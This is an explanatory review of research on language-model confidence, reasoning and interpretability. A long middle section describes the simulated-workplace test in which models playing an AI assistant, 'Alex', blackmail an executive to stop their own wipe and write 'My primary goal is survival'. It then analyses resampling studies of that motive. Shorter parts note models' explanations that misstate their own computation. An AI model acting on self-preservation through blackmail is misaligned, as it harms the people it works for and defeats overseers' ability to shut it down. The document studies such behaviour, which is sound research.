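They selected 50 questions that Gemma had answered correctly when it had the option to decline. On 25 of them, its best answer was far more likely than declining, and on the other 25 the margin was small. They took the difference between the two groups' average activations at the last token before the answer, and used it as a direction to add or subtract when steering the model. On 500 new questions, Gemma declined about 28% of the time without steering, 66.5% with the strongest steering towards low confidence, and 7.0% with the strongest steering towards high confidence.

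These are large effects, but the direction may not represent confidence that an answer is right. The researchers chose the two groups by the margin between answering and declining, and the probability of declining averaged 0.12 in one group and 0.27 in the other. A direction that encoded only a preference for the number 5 would have produced the same result. A direction taken from the first phase, where the model couldn't decline, would be a better test. Kumaran and colleagues preferred the second phase because a steering direction should come from the context where it will be applied.

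They also used mediation analysis to separate two ways steering might work. It could move probability from declining to the real options, or change how readily Gemma declined at a given level of confidence. They attribute 67.1% of the effect to the first route and 26.2% to the second. These percentages aren't shares of a whole, because the two indirect effects and the remaining direct effect (0.55, 0.22 and 0.32) add up to 1.09, while the total effect is 0.82.

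The 67.1% is also less informative than it seems. Gemma always gave its most likely reply, so it declined exactly when declining was more probable than any of the four options. Without steering, the most probable option had an average probability of 0.37 and declining had 0.25. On a question with those values, Gemma would decline if steering changed the difference by more than 0.12 in favour of declining. The researchers used that same change as their measure of the first route, so the analysis partly explains declining by the change in probabilities that produces it. The steering experiment shows that activations just before the answer control whether Gemma declines, but the mediation analysis doesn't establish that they do so by changing Gemma's judgment of whether it is right.

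### Telling a model how sure it has to be

In the fourth phase, the researchers told the models to rate their confidence silently from 0 to 100 and to answer only if it was above a threshold, which also ranged from 0 to 100. All four models declined more often at higher thresholds. Their token confidence from the first phase still predicted which questions they declined, and for GPT-4o it mattered about as much as the threshold.

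They didn't follow the instruction exactly. If a model did so, and its token confidence was the figure it compared with the threshold, then at a confidence of 80% it would be equally likely to answer or decline when the threshold was 80. For GPT-4o, the fitted threshold was:

threshold = 1.80 × confidence - 97.6

At a confidence of 80%, this gives a threshold of about 46 for GPT-4o. So when GPT-4o was instructed to answer if more than 50% sure and its confidence was 80%, it declined slightly over half the time. The corresponding thresholds were about 54 for Gemma, 67 for Qwen and 76 for DeepSeek.

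This may be excessive caution, as Kumaran and colleagues suggest for GPT-4o, but the instruction referred to a rating the model made silently, which may not match its scaled token confidence. The wording of the instruction also mattered. With the version given to the other models, Gemma declined less than 5% of the questions at every threshold below 80. The researchers then tried 20 paraphrases and used the one with which Gemma always declined at a threshold of 100.

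### Two measures that predict the same choice

The ratings from the first phase provide the study's most important result for comparing words with probabilities. In the table below, "fit" measures how well a statistical model predicts whether the language model will decline to answer in the second phase, from 0 (no help) to 1 (perfect prediction). All the fits also account for question difficulty, topic and matching Wikipedia text.

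| Model | Correlation of the two confidences | AUC, token | AUC, verbal | Fit, token | Fit, verbal | Fit, both |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 0.32 | 0.75 | 0.55 | 0.153 | 0.148 | 0.215 |
| Gemma 3 27B | 0.37 | 0.63 | 0.53 | 0.143 | 0.175 | 0.207 |
| DeepSeek 671B | 0.41 | 0.68 | 0.56 | 0.191 | 0.147 | 0.233 |
| Qwen 80B | 0.43 | 0.70 | 0.60 | 0.121 | 0.125 | 0.155 |

Verbal confidence was barely better than chance at telling right answers from wrong ones, but it predicted whether the model would decline to answer about as well as token confidence did. The two together predicted this better than either did alone. A user who asks such a model how sure it is may therefore learn something about how likely it is to decline, but very little about whether its answer is right.

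Scaling greatly changed the results for token confidence. With GPT-4o's raw probabilities, the fit was only 0.063. Kumaran and colleagues suggest that scaling gives a better reading of the model's hidden confidence. A simpler explanation is that most of the raw values are probably close to 1, where a standard regression hardly distinguishes 0.99 from 0.9999. Scaling spreads those two values out to 0.57 and 0.80.

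Scaling can also change how questions rank by confidence when there are more than two options, although the paper assumes it can't. Suppose a model gives the four options probabilities of 0.7, 0.1, 0.1 and 0.1 on one question and 0.6, 0.4, 0 and 0 on another. Before scaling, it is more confident on the first question, but a temperature of 4.1 lowers its confidence to 0.35 on the first and 0.52 on the second.

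Two measures can also predict an outcome better together than either does alone, even when both measure the same thing. If two thermometers in a room are each off by a few random degrees, their readings may correlate weakly, and using both will predict the heating bill better than using one. Stated confidence and token probability could likewise be noisy measurements of a single underlying confidence.

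Gemma's activations provide evidence against this. Kumaran and colleagues trained probes on the activations at the last token before the answer in the first phase. The probes explained 58% of the variation in token confidence, as expected, because the model computes the answer's probability from activations at that token. They also explained 39% of the variation in verbal confidence, which the model gave later, in a separate pass. Adding either measure to the activations hardly improved predictions of the other. But adding the activations to token confidence explained a further 27% of the variation in verbal confidence, and adding them to verbal confidence explained a further 45% of the variation in token confidence. The differences between the two measures are therefore not just random error, since a probe can partly predict them before the model has answered.

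After the researchers accounted for both measures of confidence, the activations still predicted whether Gemma would decline in the second phase, with an AUC of 0.77. The researchers don't know what extra information the activations contain. It doesn't seem to be hidden knowledge of the right answer, because what a probe could detect about correctness beyond those two measures didn't help predict declining.

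### How a model arrives at its stated confidence

In the companion paper, *How do LLMs Compute Verbal Confidence?* (ICML 2026), Kumaran and colleagues asked when a model forms the confidence it states. The model might compute its confidence only when asked for it, by looking back at the question and answer, or it might assess the answer while processing it and retrieve that assessment later. The main experiments used Gemma 3 27B and open-ended trivia questions. Each prompt contained a question, Gemma's earlier answer, a line break and a request for a confidence rating, in that order.

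The steering experiment mentioned in the first section supports the second account. Steering worked at the line break but not one token later. A token's activations can depend only on the text up to that point, so the activations at the line break can't reflect the request for a rating, which comes afterward.

The researchers replaced the line break's activations with those from a different question to check whether it held an assessment of the answer and not just a trace of it. Gemma's stated confidence fell when it had been confident on the original question and unsure on the other one. The opposite swap raised it. Swaps between questions with similar confidence had much less effect.

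They then blocked parts of the model's attention, the mechanism by which it draws on earlier tokens. When they stopped the last token of the prompt from drawing directly on the question and answer, about 10% of the ratings changed, no more than with a control. In a shortened prompt, blocking its access to the line break changed about 21% of the ratings. In the full prompt, blocking that access had no more effect than the control, perhaps because the assessment also reached the last token through the many tokens in between.

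The line break is therefore an important store of confidence, but not the only one. In another experiment, the researchers disrupted the answer's tokens and restored only the activations at the line break. At the layer they examined most closely, this recovered about a quarter of the lost confidence.

They also conclude that models assess their answers automatically. The experiment doesn't quite support this, because the prompt began with a statement that the model would see a question "together with an answer you previously provided before". Even before the request for a rating, this wording suggested that some kind of review would follow.

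The stored assessment was more than a summary of the answer's token probabilities. The researchers took six figures from the log-probabilities of the answer's tokens: the average, minimum, maximum and variance, and the values for the first and last tokens. Together these explained 10% of the variation in verbal confidence, and the activations at the line break explained a further 38%. The analysis tested only linear relationships, so it may understate how much the probabilities contribute. Still, the result is evidence against the idea that a model's stated confidence is based only on the probability of its own words.

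Most of these experiments suppressed the chain of thought. The researchers also tested Magistral Small, a 24-billion-parameter reasoning model from Mistral. Information about its eventual rating increased as it reasoned and was greatest at the last reasoning token. Swapping activations at the line break still changed the rating, but erasing them had no more effect than a control, probably because the model could get the same information from the reasoning.

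#### Steering before the answer

The two papers seem to disagree about the last token before the answer, the colon after "Answer". In the multiple-choice study, steering at this token changed how often Gemma declined to answer, and a probe at this token could predict Gemma's verbal confidence. In the companion paper, steering at the corresponding token, or replacing or erasing its activations, did not change verbal confidence.

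The results are compatible because the two experiments steered different outcomes. Declining is one of the replies the model can give immediately after the colon, so steering there acts directly on the choice. The model gives a rating later, after it has processed a particular answer. In the companion experiment, that answer was already in the prompt, so steering before it couldn't change the answer the model rated.

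The multiple-choice study also gave the model four options to compare before it answered, while the companion paper's open-ended questions gave it no answer to assess beforehand. This could explain why the probe in the companion paper recovered only about 20% of the variation in verbal confidence before the answer, compared with 39% in the multiple-choice study. In that study, a probe at the end of the question, before the options, recovered nothing useful.

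However, the companion paper weakens the first paper's conclusion that both kinds of confidence are readouts of a representation that exists before the answer. For verbal confidence, the only evidence for this comes from a probe, not an intervention. A question about an obscure award might produce unusual activations before the answer and a low confidence rating afterwards, even if the model bases the rating on a new assessment of the answer. Neither paper reports the direct test, which would be to steer the model before a multiple-choice answer, let it answer and then ask how confident it is.

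### Different measurements of the same answer

Researchers have reached different conclusions about which kind of confidence is better. In 2022, Saurav Kadavath and colleagues found that token probabilities were well calibrated on multiple-choice and yes-or-no questions, and had models judge whether a proposed answer was true. In 2023, Katherine Tian and colleagues reported that stated confidence was often better calibrated than token probabilities in models trained on human feedback. In 2024, Abhishek Kumar and colleagues compared the two measures with each other instead of with accuracy, and called the agreement between them "Confidence-Probability Alignment".

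Some of the disagreement may come from how researchers measure token confidence. In *Same Answer, Different Confidence*, Kim and Kang (2026) tested five open models of 7 to 9 billion parameters on each of four question sets. They asked each model for a short guess and the probability that its guess was right. They then kept the answer and stated confidence fixed, and measured the answer's token probability with different text before it.

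The same answers had an average token confidence of 0.732 after the original prompt and 0.149 after the bare question. The AUC of token confidence also fell, from 0.757 to 0.568, while that of verbal confidence, which was unchanged, was 0.702 in both cases. The choice of preceding text clearly reversed which measure had the better AUC in 8 of the 20 combinations, and which was better calibrated in 8.

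Most of the change came from the instruction to give only a short guess. This is probably because a chat model given only a question rarely starts its reply with a bare answer such as "Canberra", which is also what undermines first-token scoring.

Kim and Kang recommend that when a model uses token probability to decide whether to give an answer, the probability should be measured in the prompt that produced the answer. Kumaran and colleagues did this in the abstention study. Their results are also less vulnerable to changes in the prompt because the answers were numbered options. When Kim and Kang used a multiple-choice format, changing the prompt moved the AUC comparison by only 0.043 on average and never reversed it. But for open-ended questions, a rule such as "answer if the token confidence is above 0.7" could allow most answers under one prompt and almost none under another.

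Verbal confidence also depends on details that should be irrelevant. Kim and Kang gave the models ready-made answers to rate. On trivia questions with several accepted answers, the models rated the dataset's main form of the right answer 0.114 higher than the first listed alternative. Across all questions, they rated right answers only 0.056 higher than plausible wrong answers from another model. So on these questions, the wording of a right answer could matter more than whether the answer was right. The models also rated their own wrong answers 0.044 higher than other models' wrong answers, although nobody told them which were their own.

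Karmakar and Chatterjee found a more serious failure in small models on MMLU-Pro, a harder version of MMLU with ten options per question. The five models in their main analysis, with 3 to 7 billion parameters, answered 16–29% of the questions correctly. Their average stated confidence was 60 to 78 percentage points above their accuracy and 25 to 60 points above their token confidence. On four easier sets of questions, neither stated confidence nor token confidence was consistently better calibrated. Models also sometimes failed to state a usable confidence. With one version of the prompt, Mistral 7B gave one for only 0.2% of its answers when classifying film reviews as positive or negative.

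Grimbly found that stated confidence was worse calibrated than token confidence in the African languages, but not in English.

The two measures agree least in translation. Marashian, Palmer and von der Wense (2026) studied translations from English into five languages by two older open models, Aya 23 and Llama 3 70B, in *Speaking in Self-Assessing Tongues*. Annotators had already marked the errors in these translations. The researchers asked each model in five ways which parts of a translation it was unsure about, without telling it that the translation was its own. The rank correlation between the replies and the token probabilities was between -0.14 and 0.18, where 0 means no relationship. Neither measure was good at finding the errors.

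The stated figures were coarse, which would have weakened any correlation. Every confidence the models gave as a number was a multiple of 0.1, and almost all of Aya's were multiples of 0.2.

Stated confidence and token probability can also differ for a good reason. In translation, as in multiple-choice tests, correct wordings split the probability between them. A model that gives "sofa" and "couch" a probability of 0.5 each should still state high confidence in whichever it wrote. Marashian and colleagues use this point to argue for asking the model how confident it is, but on average stated confidence was clearly better than probability at finding errors only for Llama, and only with some ways of asking.

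## A stated motive tested by regenerating the reasoning

Models also write down motives, which are harder to check than confidence ratings because there is no list of right answers to score them against. In a test that Anthropic published in 2025, Aengus Lynch and colleagues put models in a simulated workplace, where some of them blackmailed a person. Models in this scenario sometimes write in their reasoning that they want to avoid a shutdown. A model might have blackmailed the person even without writing this, so the stated motive may not be the reason for the blackmail.

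Macar and colleagues tested this in *Thought Branches* with an adapted version of the scenario. The model plays Alex, an AI assistant with access to a consulting firm's email. The emails show that Kyle Johnson, the new chief technology officer, will wipe Alex at 5 pm, seven minutes later, that only Kyle can stop the wipe, and that he is having an affair. Some models then threaten to reveal the affair unless he cancels the wipe, and their reasoning includes statements such as "My primary goal is survival."

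### Regenerating the text from one sentence

Suppose this statement is the twelfth sentence of the reasoning. To resample it, the researchers keep the first eleven sentences and have the model continue from there 100 times, writing a new twelfth sentence each time. They compare the results with 100 continuations that keep the original twelfth sentence. The model works only from the preceding text, which is otherwise identical, so any difference beyond chance comes from the twelfth sentence.

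Some of the new continuations will begin by rephrasing the original thought, for example as "I have to survive", and these don't test anything. To exclude them, the researchers use a small language model that turns each sentence into a list of numbers representing its meaning. They count a continuation only if the similarity between its first sentence and the original is below the median in their data.

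Suppose the model resorts to blackmail in 60 of 100 continuations with the sentence and 57 of 100 without it. The researchers measure the sentence's importance by the Kullback-Leibler divergence between the two sets of outcomes:

importance = sum over outcomes of P(outcome without) × ln [P(outcome without) / P(outcome with)]

With two outcomes, blackmail and no blackmail, this is 0.57 × ln(0.57/0.60) + 0.43 × ln(0.43/0.40), or about 0.0019. The score is 0 if the sentence makes no difference, and it grows roughly with the square of the difference between the blackmail rates. If the rate without the sentence were 30%, the difference would be ten times as large and the score about a hundred times as high, at 0.18. The score is never negative, so it doesn't show whether the sentence made blackmail more or less likely.

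The 3-point difference in this example could easily be chance, since its standard error is about 7 points. The model may also leave out the twelfth sentence but return to the idea later, for example by writing "I can't let them wipe me" at sentence 20. The researchers then regenerate the text from sentence 20 and look for the idea again. If it returns at sentence 31, they regenerate from there, and they continue until it no longer appears. They define the idea's resilience as the number of rounds in which it returns, which is 2 if it returns at sentences 20 and 31 and then disappears.

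A stricter measure, counterfactual++ importance, uses only continuations in which the motive never returns. Suppose the motive returned in 80 of the 100 continuations without the original sentence. The 57% blackmail rate would then come mostly from texts that still contained the motive. If blackmail also occurred in 57% of the other texts, the score would still be 0.0019. If it occurred in only 20% of them, the score would be 0.33, and the motive would look important.

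### Results from four models

Macar and colleagues tested a 32-billion-parameter Qwen model, Qwen3 235B, Llama 3.1 Nemotron Ultra and DeepSeek R1. They took 20 chains of thought ending in blackmail from each model and generated 100 continuations for each sentence. GPT-4.1 mini sorted the responses into six categories, from accepting the wipe to explicit blackmail. It also labelled each sentence by its function, such as assessing the situation or making a plan.

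Statements about self-preservation had the lowest resilience in all four models and disappeared after about one to four rounds. Their counterfactual++ importance was about 0.001 to 0.003, which would correspond to a difference of 2 to 4 percentage points in the two-outcome example with a blackmail rate near 60%.

Effects this small are hard to distinguish from zero. Even if a sentence had no effect, comparing two sets of 100 continuations at a rate near 60% would produce an average score of about 0.01 by chance. The published scores are even lower, perhaps because many of the sentences come at points where nearly every continuation ends the same way, so any sentence there would get a low score.

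Planning sentences had higher scores. In one, the model proposed an email threatening to expose Kyle's affair. Macar and colleagues conclude that the decision comes from noticing the leverage over Kyle and forming a plan, and that the statements about survival are more like justifications after the fact. On the simpler measure, which allows a sentence's idea to return later, all kinds of sentence had looked about equally important.

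The stricter measure selects continuations by what the model wrote later, which partly produces the contrast with planning. If no later sentence resembles a plan to threaten Kyle by email, the text is unlikely to end with such an email. This problem should matter less for statements about survival. If anything, texts that never return to survival are probably less likely to end in blackmail for other reasons too, which would exaggerate the motive's importance.

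The researchers also inserted extra statements about self-preservation into the reasoning, and the blackmail rate barely changed. This is weaker evidence, since the email threads already made the threat to Alex plain and the chains came from runs that had ended in blackmail. Another sentence about survival may have added nothing new.

### Sentences the model would not have written

In many earlier experiments, researchers edited a chain of thought by hand. To find out whether this is a fair test, Macar and colleagues inserted sentences that might discourage blackmail, such as doubts or ethical objections. They wrote some by hand and took others from another model's reasoning or from a different chain by the same model. They resampled the rest by having the model continue from the chosen point many times and picking a sentence with the intended meaning.

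The first three kinds barely changed the final blackmail rate. Resampled sentences changed it much more, and some eliminated blackmail. Macar and colleagues think that text from elsewhere doesn't fit the model's reasoning, so the model ignores or overwrites it.

They also judged the immediate effect of each insertion from the 128 characters on either side. The table gives the share of insertions that had no effect and the share that changed the plan, in the blackmail scenario and in maths problems. In the remaining cases, the model acknowledged the inserted sentence but did not change its plan.

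| Inserted sentence | Blackmail, no effect | Blackmail, new plan | Maths, no effect | Maths, new plan |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Handwritten | 24.5% | 64.7% | 9.2% | 64.7% |
| From another model | 26.1% | 64.2% | 24.2% | 49.9% |
| Same model, another chain | 27.6% | 62.0% | 22.5% | 48.6% |
| Resampled | 11.4% | 67.4% | 32.3% | 55.1% |

In the blackmail scenario, handwritten sentences changed the immediate plan almost as often as resampled ones, but hardly affected the outcome, presumably because the model returned to its original plan. In maths, resampled sentences were the most likely to have no immediate effect, so resampling may only be better for some kinds of task.

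The resampled sentences may also have worked better because of their content. The model's "However, that's speculative" was an objection to the idea in the previous sentence, while the handwritten "Actually, I'm not sure about this" could follow any sentence. Either way, a handwritten edit that has no effect is poor evidence that the model's reasoning doesn't matter.

Macar and colleagues also had an AI agent write sentences, using log-probabilities to choose ones the model was likely to produce. These still had less effect than resampled sentences.

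### Why a token's probability is not enough

It would be much cheaper to read the importance of a word from its log-probability, without generating any new text. But the chance of blackmail just before a token is an average over everything that could come next:

P(blackmail) = sum over tokens of P(token) × P(blackmail | token)

A token's log-probability measures how likely the model was to choose it, but not how much that choice affects what follows. Suppose the model has written "I must stop the" and continues with "shutdown" 98% of the time and "wipe" 2% of the time. "Wipe" has a log-probability of -3.9, but if blackmail follows in 60% of cases after either word, the choice between them doesn't affect the chance of blackmail. Now suppose the model has written "I should email" and continues with "Kyle" 90% of the time and "David" 10%. Blackmail follows 70% of the time after "Kyle" and 5%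 after "David". "Kyle" has an unremarkable log-probability of -0.11, but the choice of name greatly changes the chance of blackmail.

A token's probability limits how far writing that token can shift the overall rate. The chance of blackmail was already 63.5% before the name, because the average gives most of the weight to "Kyle", so writing "Kyle" raises it by only 6.5 points. In general, the shift can't be larger than 1 minus the token's probability. But we can't infer from this limit what would have happened after the other name, where the rate is 65 points lower than after "Kyle".

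For a whole sentence, the probability is also split among different wordings, as in the Canberra example.

#### Forking tokens

In *Forking Paths in Neural Text Generation* (2024), Bigelow, Holtzman and colleagues call a token a "forking token" if replacing it with another likely token leads to a very different outcome. They had GPT-3.5 answer a question, then went through its answer token by token. At each position they tried the alternatives with a probability of at least 5% and generated 30 continuations from each.

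In one physics question, the model wrote an acceleration of 9.8 m/s², although its own equation gave 8.9, which was also an answer option. The token "9" had a probability of 54%, and "8" had 29%. The model's final answer was uncertain until it wrote "9". In a maths problem, the most likely final answer was $3,528 if the model wrote an opening bracket at one point and $504 if it wrote the word "by" instead, and both were wrong.

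Bigelow and colleagues analysed 30 questions from each of seven tasks. They found at least one abrupt change in 27–43% of answers to maths and knowledge questions, in 63% of answers to a puzzle about the last letters of names, and in none of the answers to a coin-flip puzzle. Their method may exaggerate how abrupt the changes are. According to the paper, they weight each continuation by its probability, but likely continuations already turn up more often in a random sample, so weighting them again would let a few dominate the result.

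A fork can also be likely over a whole text even if it is unlikely at each token. If each of 100 tokens had a 2% chance of sending the text towards a different answer, the chance of no fork would be only 13%. Bigelow and colleagues estimated the chance of no fork for their real texts, and the averages for the seven tasks were between 13% and 33%.

An unlikely token can matter just as much. The blog post *token level forking paths in reasoning traces some examples* describes a Qwen reasoning model answering an anatomy question. The word "anterior", which began a correct statement about a muscle's position, had a probability of only 14%. After the model wrote the statement, its chance of a correct answer rose from about 30% to 80%. The post uses a hand-picked example and only 20 continuations at each point, but a rise this large is unlikely to be noise, especially since it lasted for many tokens.

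Zur, Geiger and colleagues (2025), in *Are language models aware of the road not taken?*, connect forks with a model's activations. They gave Llama 3.2 3B a problem about a bookseller who made a 3% profit. The model worked out the cost correctly but then wrote "we can calculate the loss". The word "loss" moved most of the probability from "3% profit" to "3% loss". Activation steering towards the right answer often worked before that word and almost never afterwards. Across positions in the text, steering worked better where the right answer was still likely (correlation 0.57). This part of the study covered only four examples.

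#### Influential sentences

The sentence measure comes from earlier work on maths. In *Thought Anchors*, Bogdan, Macar and colleagues (2025) resampled 20 chains of thought from a 14-billion-parameter distilled model on ten problems that it solved between 25% and 75% of the time. Sentences that stated a plan or expressed doubt affected the answer more than those that gave a recalled fact or a calculation.

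In one problem, the model had to find how many binary digits the base-16 number 66666 has. Each base-16 digit corresponds to four binary digits, so the model's first candidate was 20. The right answer is 19, because the first 6 is 0110 in binary and the leading zero doesn't count. In sentence 13, the model wrote that it would convert the number to decimal, and resampling showed a sharp rise in its chance of getting the answer right. Forced answering didn't show this rise, because the model had chosen a good method but hadn't yet done the calculation.

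Forced answering instead gave calculations the highest scores. A calculation may supply the answer but be almost inevitable once the model has chosen its plan. Resampling scores the plan higher than such a calculation, because the model will usually do the same calculation again. The same caution applies to the blackmail results, where a sentence about survival could have little effect because something earlier had already made the outcome likely.

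### What a small effect leaves open

Macar and colleagues write in their conference abstract that self-preservation sentences "are not a meaningful driver of blackmail". In the paper's discussion, they call the result a null finding and say it isn't definitive evidence about whether self-preservation is occurring in current models. The claim in the discussion is easier to defend, because the experiment tests the effect of writing a motive down, and a model could have the motive without writing it down.

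The stricter measure removes an idea only from the chosen sentence onwards. If the model has already written at sentence 3 that it must prevent the wipe, that sentence remains in every continuation from sentence 12, so resampling sentence 12 shows only what repeating the motive adds. Bogdan and colleagues raise the related problem that a later step may have several sufficient causes. If either of two sentences would be enough to produce the blackmail, removing one at a time has no effect, and both look unimportant.

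Other kinds of sentence can also express a self-preservation motive. *Thought Branches* gives an example of a planning sentence in which the model decides to email Kyle and threaten to expose the affair "unless he cancels the wipe." The plan is meant to stop the wipe, but the sentence's effect counts towards the planning score. The low score for self-preservation therefore applies to explicit statements about survival, and the high score for planning may partly reflect the same motive.

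The motive could come from the prompt. Before the model reads any email, its instructions tell it to consider what its situation implies for its "ability to continue pursuing your goals". These instructions stay the same in every continuation, so resampling can't measure their effect. *Can you make models believe false facts in the prompt?* (2026) gives an example of a prompt's influence from tests based on the same blackmail scenario, mostly with 120 runs per condition. The researchers gave a model one of four goals. Only a goal that put results above ethics raised the blackmail rate, and only when it was in the system prompt (the standing instructions a developer writes for a model).

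Macar and colleagues argue that a model has to write out its goals and conclusions when a situation is too complex to work through in a single pass. If so, a motive that mattered should appear in the text and have an effect there. This is plausible for the plan, because the model has to work out who can stop the wipe and what would persuade him. But a preference for avoiding the wipe doesn't need to be worked out, so it could shape each step without appearing in any of them, much as the professor's opinion did when the same researchers transplanted hinted reasoning into an unhinted prompt.

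A more direct test would keep Kyle's affair and the conflict over company strategy, remove the planned wipe, and compare the blackmail rates. A large drop would show that the threat to the model matters, whatever the model writes about survival. It still wouldn't show whether the model is trying to survive, playing the part of an AI in a story, or trying to protect its work for the firm.

### The cost of resampling

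The chains in *Thought Anchors* averaged 144 sentences and 4,208 tokens. A continuation from a random point would average about 2,100 tokens, so sampling 100 continuations from every sentence would take about 30 million tokens per chain. At $2 per million tokens, the price Bigelow and colleagues paid for GPT-3.5, that would cost about $60. Resampling at every token would take nearly 900 million tokens and cost about $1,800. Bigelow and colleagues used only about a million tokens per text, but their texts were much shorter.

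If the 80 blackmail chains were of similar length, testing them would take about 2.4 billion tokens, not counting the extra rounds for measuring resilience. Macar and colleagues therefore consider the method better suited to studying a model after the fact than to monitoring it in real time. The tester also has to supply the first part of the model's reasoning, which outsiders can't do with leading closed models, whose reasoning is hidden.

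One way to save money is to generate many chains but resample only once from each sentence. In their hiring study, Macar and colleagues did this with 500 chains for each version of a CV, then grouped sentences with similar meanings and averaged their effects. Chains containing "Therefore, the answer is no" ended in a rejection 99% of the time, but writing that sentence had almost no effect because the earlier reasoning had already settled the decision. For one CV, "But the question is whether he should be interviewed" raised the chance of an interview by 7.5 percentage points.

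Activations may eventually provide an estimate that takes less compute. Zur and colleagues trained a probe to predict the distribution of Llama's final answers from its activations partway through a text. The probe's average error, measured by Kullback-Leibler divergence, was 0.11, compared with 0.19 for a similar probe that used the activations of Gemma 2 2B reading the same text. Llama's activations therefore seem to contain information about where its reasoning is heading that another model can't get as easily from the words. But the study used only ten questions and tested the probes on held-out tokens from the training texts, so the probes might do worse on a new text. Training them would also still require resampled continuations.

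## An addition problem whose internal steps were traced

Resampling can test whether writing down a motive affects what a model does, but nobody knows what the model's real motive was. A sum is simpler because it takes few steps. Researchers at Anthropic traced some of these steps inside Claude 3.5 Haiku, a 2024 model, and compared them with the model's own explanation.

In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025) asked Claude for the sum of 36 and 59 in one word, and it answered 95. Asked how it got this, Claude wrote that it had added the ones to get 15, "carried the 1" and added the tens to get 9. Schools teach this method, but the traced computation looked different. One route produced an estimate of the sum, near 92, and another gave its last digit, 5. The closest number to 92 that ends in 5 is 95, so the two routes together give the answer without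 a carry. The researchers found the same routes when they traced the "95" in the conversation where Claude gave its explanation.

Lindsey and colleagues attribute the mismatch to training. Claude learned to explain addition by imitating explanations in its training text, but learned to add by a different process. Claude's explanation is partly right, since the last digits 6 and 9 did produce the 5, but it leaves out the estimate.

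### How the tracing works

Besides attention, each layer of a language model has a network of artificial neurons that processes the information at each token. Many neurons respond to several unrelated things, which makes them hard to interpret. In *Circuit Tracing*, Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues (2025) therefore trained a substitute that imitates the neurons' output. The substitute for Claude had 30 million units, called features, of which about 235 were active at a typical token. To learn what a feature represents, the researchers looked at the texts that activate it. For addition, they also plotted each feature's response to all 10,000 sums of two numbers from 0 to 99.

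For a given prompt, the researchers calculate how much each active feature contributes to later features and to the answer. A feature's contribution is its activation multiplied by the strength of its connection to the later feature or the answer. There can be millions of connections, so a program removes the least influential parts and the researchers group similar features by hand. They also include an error term, which they can't interpret, to make up for whatever the substitute failed to reproduce.

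In the diagram for 36 + 59, a feature for adding a number near 36 to a number near 60 leads to a feature for a sum near 92. Separately, a "lookup" feature for last digits of 6 and 9 leads to a feature for sums ending in 5.

A feature becomes active when a weighted sum of its inputs passes a threshold. Suppose a single feature responded to both 1 + 4 and 2 + 3, because both make 5. The problems 1 + 3 and 2 + 4 contain the same four numbers, so their weighted sums have the same total, and the feature would also respond to at least one of them, though neither makes 5. The model therefore needs an intermediate lookup step that recognises particular pairs of digits, like a memorised addition table.

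### Checks on the two routes

The diagram describes the substitute, so the researchers tested its predictions on Claude itself. They reversed groups of features by setting each feature to the negative of its original value. Reversing the features for a last digit of 6 or 9 suppressed the last-digit route but left the "near 92" features mostly intact. Reversing the features for the numbers' approximate sizes did the opposite. This is good evidence for two separate routes. It also shows that Claude's explanation left out something that affected the answer, since the school method involves no estimate.

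The effects on the answer are less informative about carrying. When the researchers reversed the features for the 6, Claude confidently answered 98, as if the last digits had been 9 and 9. But 98 is also what the school method gives for 39 + 59. Reversing the features for the 9 produced 91, not the 92 that 6 + 6 would suggest, and Ameisen and colleagues warn against reading too much into such numbers.

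Lindsey and colleagues found the same 6 + 9 lookup feature active in a citation of volume 36 of the journal *Polymer*, where Claude had to supply the year, 1995. Replacing it with the 9 + 9 feature changed the year to 1998. This shows that the feature affects the last digit in very different contexts, but it doesn't test whether the tens digit depends on a carry, because 6 + 9 and 9 + 9 both need one. Swapping in the feature for 1 + 4 would be more informative, since that sum also ends in 5 but needs no carry. In 36 + 59, this swap should lower the answer to 85 if the tens digit depends on a carry, and leave it at 95 if the tens digit comes from the estimate.

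### Evidence from wrong answers

The probability of "95" doesn't show which of the two accounts is correct, because a model will make 95 nearly certain whether it carries correctly, combines an estimate with a last digit, or has memorised every two-digit sum.

Wrong answers are more informative, because different faults favour different ones. The sums 36 + 59 and 41 + 54 both make 95, but only the first needs a carry:

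| Fault | 36 + 59 | 41 + 54 |
|---|---|---|
| Missed carry | 85 | No effect |
| Unneeded carry | No effect | 105 |
| Estimate much too low | 85 | 85 |
| Estimate much too high | 105 | 105 |
| Wrong last digit, right estimate | Near 95 | Near 95 |

An answer of 85 to the first problem fits either account, so a tester has to compare the two problems. The model doesn't have to make a mistake for this, because it gives some probability to wrong answers even when it answers correctly. One possible measure is:

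lean = log P(sum - 10) - log P(sum + 10)

Suppose that on 36 + 59 a model gives 85 a probability of 0.004 and 105 a probability of 0.0005, so the lean is ln(0.004/0.0005) = 2.08. If it gives both answers a probability of 0.001 on 41 + 54, the lean is 0. The difference suggests missed carries. It can't come from a general tendency to avoid three-digit numbers, since that would affect both problems. One pair of problems could still differ by chance or because one problem is more familiar, so the tester would need many pairs. Using log-probabilities takes far fewer runs than counting answers, since 85 would appear only about four times in 1,000 runs.

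A poor estimate could still look like a missed carry. An estimate based mainly on the tens digits would start from 80 for 36 + 59 and from 90 for 41 + 54, so it would fall short more often in the first problem. The tester could separate the two explanations by varying the total of the last digits. Missed carries should appear abruptly when the total reaches 10, while the shortfall in the estimate should grow gradually with the total.

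Other mechanisms would produce different patterns of wrong answers. Ameisen and colleagues discuss work by Subhash Kantamneni and Max Tegmark, who found that a model's activations represent a number's size along with its remainders after division by 2, 5, 10 and 100. If a model worked out the last digit from the remainders for 2 and 5 and got only the remainder for 2 wrong, it might answer 90 or 100 instead of 95.

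In *Understanding Addition In Transformers*, Quirke and Barez (2023) trained a much smaller, one-layer model only to add. The model processed the digits in parallel streams and used different algorithms for different positions. They used this mechanism to explain why the model had high loss on a rare kind of problem, meaning that it gave the correct output a low probability. Inferring a mechanism from errors is harder, because several mechanisms can fail on the same problems.

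The interventions on Claude avoid some of this difficulty because the researchers know which part they disturbed. When they reversed the lookup feature for 6 and 9, Claude spread its probability over a range of about five numbers. This fits a model that has lost the last digit but still has a good estimate of the sum.

### Answers and probes that disagree

In the addition example, an internal measurement contradicted the model's explanation. A probe can also contradict the model's answer, and some researchers have compared such cases to lying. Liu, Casper and colleagues (2023) examined these cases in two early models, GPT2-XL and GPT-J, in *Cognitive Dissonance*. They took each model's answer from the probabilities of two options and trained a probe to judge from the activations whether an answer was correct.

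In the opening example, the model is asked whether Sting is a police officer. It gives "yes" a probability of 0.70 and "no" 0.20, while the probe assigns a 90% probability to "yes" being wrong. The model is more likely to have answered "yes" because Sting was the singer of The Police than because it intended to mislead.

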